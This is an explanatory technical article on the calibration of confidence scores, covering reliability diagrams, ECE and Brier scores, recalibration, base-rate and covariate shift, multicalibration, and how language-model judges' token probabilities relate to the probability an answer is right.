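# When a Confidence Score Can Be Trusted: Calibration on a Question Distribution and Language-Model Judges

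## Classifiers, confidence and language models as judges

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or an answer as correct or incorrect. Most classifiers also output a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the chosen class is right. Testing a classifier requires reference labels, the classes treated as correct in the test. These usually come from human raters or from something checkable, such as the known answer to an arithmetic problem. Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's choice matches the reference label.

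Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

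### The definition

Write x for an item, y for its reference label (1 or 0), and p(x) for the predicted probability that y is 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call the predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

The equation means that among all items that received the prediction v, the share with label 1 is v. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. The equation averages over a particular mix of items, so a predictor can satisfy it on one mix and violate it on another.

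Calibration is defined for groups of predictions, so a single prediction can't be calibrated in any useful sense. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of one item with confidence 0.7. The outcome is 0 or 1, so the error is either 0.7 or 0.3. Ten such items are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) considers only the class the network picks, and requires that picks with confidence p be right a fraction p of the time. Lane describes this as the most common form of calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that it is much weaker than requiring the probabilities of all the classes to be jointly calibrated.

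### A worked example

Suppose a classifier reads twenty answers to arithmetic questions and gives each a probability of being correct. The numbers are invented.

| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 is below the diagonal, the point for 0.6 is on it and the point for 0.2 is above it. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence, with predictions too close to 0 and 1. Real classifiers output many different values, so analysts first sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin.

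The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. For the table, the ECE is (10/20 × 0.2) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.2) = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome over individual items, without binning. Lower scores are better. Each of the seven correct answers at 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total over all twenty answers is 5.10, which gives a score of 0.255. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

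ECE is more popular but also more fragile. With few items in a bin, chance alone can separate accuracy from confidence. A classifier whose 0.9 confidence is exactly right will still get seven or fewer out of ten items correct about 7% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) notes that this biases ECE upwards. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two items, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an ECE of zero. If each prediction moves very slightly towards its own label, the ECE jumps to almost 0.5, because each item now forms its own group. Binning doesn't solve this, since the ECE is then either zero or almost 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Small differences in ECE between studies that use different bins therefore deserve little weight.

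### Calibrated and useless

A classifier that instead gives every answer a probability of 0.6, the overall share correct in the table, has an ECE of zero, because all the answers fall into one group and 60% of that group is correct. This constant classifier is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help tell a good answer from a bad one.

It lacks ordering, which is how well the scores rank better answers above worse ones, regardless of their exact values. A common measure of ordering is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant classifier gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the classifier in the table gets 0.63. Adding the same amount to every score changes the calibration but not the AUROC.

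People often confuse calibration with ordering, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time, and credits calibration with flagging the better model's errors. But a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is also calibrated, and its scores can't flag errors because they don't rank right answers above wrong ones.

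The Brier score reflects both calibration and ordering, so a classifier with no information about individual answers can beat one that has some. The constant classifier scores 0.24, better than the 0.255 of the classifier in the table, whose overconfidence raises its score by more than its ordering lowers it. Changing the table classifier's three outputs from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 lowers its Brier score to 0.225 and leaves the ordering intact.

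### Recalibration

Recalibration uses labelled examples to learn how to replace a model's confidence scores with better calibrated ones, without changing the model itself. The model must not have trained on these examples, and the usual methods assume that they resemble the items it will score later.

Platt scaling converts a classifier's raw score z into a probability using an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))). For a neural network with two classes, z is the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The fitting procedure picks the a and b that make the held-out labels most likely. The parameter a stretches or squeezes the scores, and b shifts them. John Platt devised the method for support vector machines, whose raw scores are distances from a boundary, not probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against using probabilities in place of raw scores, because the curve then fits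 overconfident classifiers badly and distorts the output of a classifier that was already calibrated. Logits avoid the second problem because setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives back the original probability.

Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides the logits of all the classes by a single number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together; with two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does too. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. In 2026, Brom still describes it as the standard method but cautions that one temperature can work unevenly across the range of confidence. In the table, for example, the top row needs a temperature of about 2.6, the bottom row needs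 about 3.4, and the middle row needs none.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never goes down. It fits the step function that meets this condition with the smallest squared error on the labelled examples. For the table it returns the observed shares, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. If only one of the five answers at 0.6 had been correct, the middle row would have fallen below the bottom one, and the method would have merged the two rows into a single step at 0.3. It can therefore create ties, but it never reverses an order. This flexibility is a drawback when labels are scarce, because the steps then follow chance variation in the sample. On the same photographs, isotonic regression reduced ECE only to 5.0%.

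### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

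A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, and these must be converted into probabilities for answers. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, list the steps: matching tokens to the permitted answers, discarding the probability on all other tokens, and rescaling the remainder to sum to one. If a model gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with 0.20 scattered over other tokens, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75. This calculation does not establish that "yes" is right 75% of the time.

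Token probabilities are often unavailable. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns them for at most the five most probable tokens at each position, and returns none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns none. Since September 2026, another option has been the decision model, which returns a probability for each answer the user lists and writes no text. The first commercial example was Jev, from the company TypeSafe.

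### Language models as judges

In this literature, a judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or accept a model's outputs. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical set-up, in which the prompt contains the material to be judged, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and the reply contains a verdict, often with an explanation. Judges are attractive mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

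The judging format depends on how many candidates go into the prompt. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the C's are the candidates and R is the result. In pointwise judging, the judge reads one candidate and, for example, rates a summary from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it reads two and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it reads three or more together and scores or ranks them.

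Pairwise judging helps when differences are subtle, but it scales badly, since sixteen answers make 120 pairs. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to judge each pair in both orders. This doubles the number of calls to 240. Pointwise judging needs sixteen calls, and listwise judging can use one long prompt.

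A judge's verdict can depend on the format. Li and colleagues note that a judge may rate answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, and still pick B when it compares the two directly. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A test of a judge in one format is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform in another.

### Where a judge's confidence comes from

The simplest source of a confidence value is the score itself, but converting a score into a probability takes labelled examples and a recalibration method. Without them, a user has no basis for reading a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 as a probability of 0.75 just because it lies three quarters of the way up the scale.

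A second source is the set of probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 5, each with probability 0.5. The remaining probability for the first answer is 0.4 on a score of 4 and 0.1 on a 3, while for the second it is 0.3 on a 2 and 0.2 on a 1. Both printed scores are 5, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.3. This method works only if the probabilities are spread across several scores. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that the top probability rises above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured data format, so it does little to distinguish a safe verdict from a doubtful one.

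The judge can also state a percentage, as in "I am 80% sure". This needs no access to the model's internals and works on almost any task, but the number changes with the wording of the request. This method can be combined with the previous one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write a confidence beginning "0." and then averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit the model prints.

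Finally, one can run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. If it accepts an answer in eight of ten runs, the agreement is 0.8. This takes ten calls instead of one, and it measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time has an agreement of 1.0.

These sources can disagree about the same verdict, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model may be well calibrated on one and badly on another. A claim that a judge is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless the source is specified.

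### What people do with the scores

A language-model judge's scores are commonly used in three ways. The first is to accept or reject an individual answer, typically by comparing its score with a threshold. A variant accepts the judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge or a person. The second is to pick the best of several answers to the same question. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), for instance, tests judges on choosing among sixteen answers. The third is to report a pass rate, the share of a model's answers that count as acceptable.

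*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of scores that are in the right order but at the wrong level. A worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale on which 7 or more means acceptable. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries perfectly and so identifies the best one, but each of its scores is four points too low. It therefore rejects all three summaries that the worker would accept, and puts the pass rate at 0% instead of the 60% given by the worker's ratings.

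## Why calibration depends on which questions are asked

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It gets all the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so it is perfectly calibrated. On a test where 90% of the questions are hard, its accuracy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, but its confidence is still 0.8. The model is the same on both tests, and only the question distribution (the questions it faces and their relative frequencies) is different.

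If a share h of the questions is hard, the model's accuracy is 1 − 0.4h, which equals 0.8 only when half the questions are hard. The model is overconfident when more than half are hard and underconfident when fewer are.

The same reasoning applies to any classifier. Write q(x) for the true probability that item x has label 1, and D(x) for the item's share of the question distribution. Among the items that receive the prediction v, the share with label 1 is

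E[y | p(x) = v] = Σ D(x) q(x) / Σ D(x),

where both sums run over the items with p(x) = v. This is a weighted average of true probabilities, and the question distribution supplies the weights. Calibration requires the average to equal v. If every item in the sum has a true probability of exactly v, the weights don't matter. If even one item has a different probability, a distribution that puts all its weight on that item breaks the calibration. So a predictor is calibrated on every mix of items only if it gives each item its true probability.

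That standard is very hard for a judge to meet. When the reference label is a checkable answer, the full text of the question and answer determines whether the answer is right, so the true probability for each item is 0 or 1. Only a judge that never makes a mistake would meet the standard. The 60% for hard questions is an average over many such items. The standard is slightly less strict for human ratings, because raters disagree and the probability of a good rating can lie between 0 and 1.

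Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated predictors can disagree about the same day, with one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%. Both can be calibrated because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

### Sorting questions by difficulty afterwards

A natural response to the example is to check calibration separately on easy and hard questions. This is sound if the tester sorts the questions by something visible beforehand, such as the number of digits, but not if the results decide which questions count as hard.

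Suppose an improved model gives easy questions a confidence of 1.0 and hard ones 0.6. It answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 right, which matches its confidence. Someone then labels the 40 questions it missed "very hard" and the other 60 "moderately hard". The model now looks badly overconfident on the first group, where its accuracy is 0%, and badly underconfident on the second, where its accuracy is 100%. Any forecaster who uses probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 will fail a test that groups questions by whether the model got them right, however good the forecasts are.

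*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the point with rain forecasts made a year ahead for ten days in two cities. The forecast chance of rain is 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were given a 0.8 chance of rain, while equally sunny days in B were given 0.2. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, and it is unreasonable to expect accurate forecasts for a group of days that can be identified only by their outcome.

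The same point can be shown algebraically. Calibration on a group requires the average of (y − v) to be zero among the group's items with prediction v. If the group is "items with label 1", the average of y(y − v) over all items with prediction v must be zero. For a calibrated predictor, that average is v(1 − v), which is zero only when v is 0 or 1. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, also conclude that calibration on groups defined by the outcome requires the prediction to equal the outcome, which is impossible when labels are noisy.

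A milder form of the trap is common in testing. A tester may define difficulty as the share of other models that missed a question, or build a test from questions that earlier models failed. Both methods favour questions with surprising answers, and whether an answer is surprising depends partly on the outcome. The resulting overconfidence is a real problem for anyone who plans to use the model on questions selected this way, but it is only weak evidence that the model failed to use information available to it.

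### Correcting for a different base rate

The base rate is the true share of items in a class, such as harmful messages among all messages. It often differs between testing and use. Harmful messages are rare, so a developer may test a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones to avoid labelling thousands of harmless messages. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a medical example, a case-control study with half patients and half healthy people. A model trained on such data gives probabilities that are wrong for the general population.

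The correction is simplest in odds, p/(1 − p). Write s for the score and π for the base rate. Bayes' theorem gives

P(y = 1 | s) / P(y = 0 | s) = [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The left-hand side is the odds that a message with score s is harmful. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often harmful messages get this score than harmless ones do. Suppose it stays the same when the base rate changes from π to π′. Writing the equation for each base rate and dividing one by the other gives

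new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 0.9 that is calibrated at a base rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 10%, the formula multiplies these odds by 1/9, giving odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 0.5. At 1%, it multiplies the original odds by 1/99, giving odds of 1 to 11 and a probability of about 0.08.

Counting messages gives the same result. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 messages and gives a score of 0.9 to 45% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

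| Base rate | Harmful, scored 0.9 | Harmless, scored 0.9 | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,250 | 250 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 450 | 450 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 45 | 495 | 0.08 |

The classifier responds to each kind of message exactly as before. But when only 1% of messages are harmful, there are so many harmless ones that the small fraction it wrongly flags outnumbers the harmful messages it catches. This matters for judges in everyday use, where the failures they are meant to detect are often rare.

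The correction adds the same number to the logit of every score, −2.2 when the base rate falls from 50% to 10% and −4.6 when it falls from 50% to 1%. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and a known b. The scores keep their order, but each original score now corresponds to a lower probability of harm. The threshold for flagging only messages that are more likely harmful than not therefore rises from 0.5 on the original score to 0.9 at a base rate of 10%, and to 0.99 at 1%.

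*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs this correction. A simple symptom of the problem is an average prediction far from the share of positive labels. The online post *model scores is a questionable concept* describes this symptom in a model trained on artificially balanced data. The writer had stopped calling such outputs probabilities, but later decided that they were probabilities with the wrong base rate. The later view is more useful because it suggests the repair, which is to correct the base rate.

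The correction can't remove errors already in the scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that the correction doesn't change the size of the error in log-odds, but may increase or decrease the error in probability. For example, suppose that at a 50% base rate the score is 0.95 when it should be 0.9, an error of 0.05. At a base rate of 10%, the corrected score is 0.68 when it should be 0.5, and at 1% it is 0.16 when it should be 0.08.

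### When the new base rate is unknown

The formula needs the new base rate, which users often don't know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled items. Their method starts from the old base rate, corrects every score, uses the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on a neural network trained on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%, and correcting the scores with it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%, so the method recovered most of the possible gain despite overestimating the base rate.

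All of this assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement when the training examples were chosen only by their class. The assumption fails when the mix of items within a class changes. Suppose the harmless messages now include more news reports about violence, and the share of harmless messages that score 0.9 rises from 5% to 15%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3. At a base rate of 10%, a message that scores 0.9 then has a 0.25 probability of being harmful, not the 0.5 that the formula gives. The iterative method would not reveal the mistake, because it attributes any change in the scores to the base rate.

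The assumption that only the base rate changes is especially doubtful when a language-model judge scores answers from a new model. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, which changes the base rate, but its remaining errors may also be more plausible and so get higher scores. Correcting only for the base rate would then leave the judge's scores too high.

### Two kinds of shift

Label shift is a change in the base rate while the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the probability of each label, given the input, stays fixed. The opening example is a covariate shift if the input is the question type, because the accuracy on each type stays the same.

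*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) links these two shifts, and their different effects on a classifier, to the direction of cause and effect. A model that uses age and cholesterol to predict a future heart attack is predicting an outcome from its causes. A hospital with older patients has a different mix of inputs, but the risk at a given age and cholesterol level may be the same. A model that uses chest pain to detect a current heart attack is predicting a cause from its effect. Heart attacks may be more or less common at another clinic, while their symptoms stay the same. On this account, the first model keeps its calibration and the second keeps its AUROC. If a third factor causes both the input and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, calibration and AUROC may both change.

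The claim about calibration holds for a predictor that equals the true probability at every input. For example, a model that gives 1.0 to easy questions and 0.6 to hard ones has an average confidence of 0.64 when 90% of the questions are hard, which matches its accuracy. The claim doesn't hold for a predictor that is right only on average among items with the same score. The model in the opening example was calibrated on the even mix but lost its calibration when only the mix of inputs changed. In his simulation, van Amsterdam uses the stricter standard and measures the gap between the predicted and true probability at each input. *Shift Happens* (2021) also warns that a covariate shift can hurt any classifier that falls short of the best possible one.

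The empirical support is also limited. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 published tests of cardiovascular models in new settings and found that the AUROC varied more for models that predict the future than for diagnostic models, as the theory implies. But only 16 of those tests concerned diagnostic models.

Under covariate shift, old labels remain useful if the tester knows how the mix has changed. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows that the calibration error on the new mix equals a weighted error on the old one. Each item's weight is its frequency in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old mix. In the opening example, hard questions get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and easy ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A test with 50 right answers on 50 easy questions and 30 right answers on 50 hard ones then gives (50 × 0.2 + 30 × 1.8)/100 = 0.64, the correct accuracy on the new mix,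 without any new labels. The method fails for questions that never occurred in the old mix, because they have no old labels to reweight.

### Calibration on many groups at once

Instead of reweighting for each new mix, one can require calibration on many groups from the start. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, on every group in the collection. The groups can overlap. For a judge, they might include medical questions, answers containing numbers, and answers longer than 200 words, and a single answer may belong to all three. Membership must depend only on information available before the outcome, so the mayor's sunny days would not qualify as a group.

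Their algorithm looks for a group and a prediction value where the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts the predictions there to close the gap, and repeats. Closing a gap g on a share m of all items lowers the mean squared error by m × g². The error can't fall below zero, so the process must stop. In the opening example, the algorithm would raise the score for easy questions from 0.8 to 1.0 and lower the score for hard ones from 0.8 to 0.6. Each of these two steps lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so it falls from 0.16 to 0.12.

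Manggala and colleagues apply a related idea to language models that answer questions. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024), a fixed rule assigns each question and answer to exactly one group, and the requirement is

E[y | p(x) = v, x in group g] = v

for every group g and value v. In their example, four answers all have a confidence of 0.8, and their true probabilities of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the confidence is calibrated overall. But a user who asks only about the topic of the first two answers gets 65% right answers, and a user interested in the last two gets 95%. The groups can come from any fixed rule. In their own version, a small language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and an algorithm divides the resulting space into regions of similar texts.

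### What the stronger guarantees cost

Manggala and colleagues recalibrate by sorting the labelled answers in each group into bins by confidence, then replacing each confidence with the share of answers in its bin that were right. They prove that, with a chosen high probability, the new confidence in every bin of every group is off by at most a stated error. For an error of 0.1, they recommend about 300 labels per bin when there are 1,000 labels in total, and about 500 per bin when there are 20,000. So 1,000 labels are enough for only three bins, while 20,000 are enough for forty, such as five bins in each of eight groups.

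These figures assume correct labels. If a language model supplies the labels and can be off by 0.1 on average at a given confidence, the guaranteed error grows by 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.15 then takes more than 1,000 labels per bin, compared with about 250 when the labels are correct.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that calibration across overlapping groups to within an error of ε, measured by ECE, takes about 1/ε³ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. The original algorithm from 2017 needed about 1/ε⁷. Ordinary calibration takes only about 1/ε², because a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is enough. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of labels by eight for overlapping groups, compared with four for ordinary calibration.

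The first methods to reach the 1/ε³ rate produced randomized predictors, which can give the same item different scores on different runs. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reach it with a predictor that always gives the same item the same score. Their bound on the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra labels. However, the running time of the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of groups. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, describe multicalibration as requiring many labels and much computation.

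These rates protect small groups less than they appear to, because the ECE in these results weights each group's error by the group's share of all items. An overall ECE of 0.01 is therefore possible no matter how wrong the confidence scores are on a group that makes up 1% of the items.

### Which new distributions the groups cover

Multicalibration gives some protection against covariate shift. The weight w(x) of item x is its frequency in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one. The average of (y − v) on the new mix equals the average of w(x)(y − v) on the old mix. If w is constant on each of several non-overlapping groups, this second average is a weighted sum of the groups' average errors, which multicalibration keeps small. A predictor calibrated separately on easy and hard questions is therefore calibrated on any mix of the two, as long as the proportions within each group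 don't change.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the average error on every new mix of questions whose weights are proportional to a function in a chosen collection. Groups are special cases of these weighting functions. If the new mix contains only one group, the bound is the original tolerance divided by that group's share of the old mix, so a tolerance of 0.01 becomes 0.2 for a group that was 5% of the old mix. If the weights lie outside the collection, the bound grows with their distance from the nearest function in it.

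This protection does not cover label shift, because label-shift weights depend on the outcome. Adding these weights to the collection would not help, because a calibrated predictor could satisfy them only if all its predictions were 0 or 1, by the same algebra as in the sunny-days example. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to some groups that depend on both inputs and outcomes, but only to ones that a useful predictor can satisfy. A user who expects a new base rate still needs the odds correction, even with a multicalibrated judge.

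No finite list of groups covers every covariate shift either. Suppose half the hard questions are word problems and half are long divisions, and the model gets 90% of the word problems and 30% of the long divisions right. If it gives every hard question a score of 0.6, the score is calibrated on hard questions as a group, but the model's accuracy on a test of only long divisions is 0.3. Adding a group for long divisions fixes this case, but accuracy can vary in the same way within that group.

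With k groups, there are at most 2^k combinations of membership, or 1,024 for ten groups. There are far more possible questions and answers, so many very different items share a combination. Whenever a judge gives the same score to right and wrong answers with the same combination, that score will be miscalibrated on some new mix of those answers. A small sample of labels isn't enough to fix this by adding groups until each contains a single item. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions.

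Fixed groups have a further limit, as Manggala and colleagues acknowledge, because the range of things people ask about may keep growing. A rule for forming groups will still assign a new kind of question to some group, so the question's score will be based on labels for older questions. Checking whether that score is reliable requires labels for the new questions.

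## Token probabilities and the probability that an answer is right

Suppose a language model can give only five replies when someone asks it for the capital of France. The probabilities are invented.

| Reply | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.35 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.10 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "Rome" | 0.15 | Rome |
| "The capital of France is Rome" | 0.15 | Rome |

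The probability of the token "Paris" depends on where it appears in the reply. It is 0.35 at the start, and 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 after the words "The capital of France is". The probability that the model answers Paris, in any wording, is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.70.

None of these numbers is the probability that Paris is right. Paris is right, so the 0.70, like any single prediction, can be assessed only together with other predictions.

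Calibration of tokens doesn't guarantee calibration of answers. A model has next-token calibration if, for example, the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 come next in real text 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite strong evidence that base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions, have this property. When a multiple-choice question is answered with a single letter, the probability of that token is also the probability of the answer. On an open question, the token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "Paris" or "It's Paris", which doesn't change the answer.

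### How likely the model is to say yes

An accurate predictor of text can give a false answer a high probability. Suppose 60% of the texts that discuss some popular misconception endorse it. A base model asked whether the misconception is true matches those texts exactly if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, although the correct answer is no. A few such questions in a large test have little effect on measured calibration, but a test made up of them would show severe overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their own results to fail for this reason on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

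Training with rewards separates the two probabilities in another way. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes "yes" right with probability 0.7, and the model says "yes" with probability q. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is to say "yes" every time. Training to predict text instead rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the correct continuation. The expected value is then 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. So the reward pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1 even though "yes" is right only 70% of the time. The model may still be able to state 70% when someone asks for a percentage, but its token probabilities no longer show it.

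### Near certainty after faulty reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of a final answer a to a question x is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(a | x, r).

The answer token's probability after one reasoning text r is only P(a | x, r), the probability of the answer given that particular text. Suppose six out of ten reasoning texts conclude that a length is 2 inches, four conclude that it is 3, and the model then repeats the text's conclusion with probability 0.99. The model answers 2 with a probability of about 0.6, even though the token probability is 0.99 each time. If 2 is correct, about four in ten answers are wrong despite having a token probability of 0.99.

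In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning converges on 3, the probability of that answer rises sharply and ends higher than it was without reasoning. Across their tests, reasoning usually raised accuracy but made token-based scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority remained a reliable signal.

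*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar effect in text-only tests, where reasoning raised models' confidence in their answers, especially the wrong ones. In contrast, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning usually improved calibration when models stated their confidence. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 settings. A model that states its confidence can take account of doubts and abandoned attempts in its reasoning, whereas the probability of the answer token mostly reflects how well the token fits the last few lines before it.

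This matters for judges because they often write a critique before their verdict. If the critique ends by approving the answer, the probability of "yes" as the next token will be close to 1, whether or not the critique is sound.

### Grouping replies by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues asked when the probability of a meaning, like the 0.70 for Paris, matches the frequency of being right. Their definition starts with a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and a reply z and assigns the reply to one of a finite number of classes. In the example, B puts three replies in the class Paris and two in the class Rome. If p(z | x) is the probability of the reply z, the probability of class k is

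π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all replies z with B(x, z) = k.

Let k* be the most probable class. Its probability is the model's confidence, and the model counts as right if the reference answer y also falls in k*. The model is calibrated with respect to B on a question distribution D if, for every value v,

P[B(x, y) = k* | π(k* | x) = v] = v,

where D supplies the questions and reference answers.

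The definition depends on B as well as on D. For a question about a date of birth, one choice of B might group replies by exact date and another by year. Grouping by year raises both the confidence in the top class and the chance that it is right, but not necessarily by the same amount, so a model can be calibrated for years and overconfident for dates. The definition also covers only the top class, so the 0.30 for Rome doesn't have to match how often such answers are right.

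A real model has too many possible replies to add up all their probabilities, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 replies to each question and count how many fall in each class.

### Why training on text might produce calibrated answers

Base models learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y | x) over the training text. Consider a group of questions on which a model has a confidence of 0.7 but its top class is right only 60% of the time. Now change the probability of the top class from 0.7 to v, by multiplying the probability of every reply in it by v/0.7 and that of every other reply by (1 − v)/0.3. The average loss on these questions changes by

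−0.6 log(v/0.7) − 0.4 log((1 − v)/0.3).

With natural logarithms, this reaches its minimum of about −0.023 at v = 0.6. So the model could have reduced its loss by lowering its confidence to match its accuracy. If its accuracy had been 70%, no value of v would have reduced the loss.

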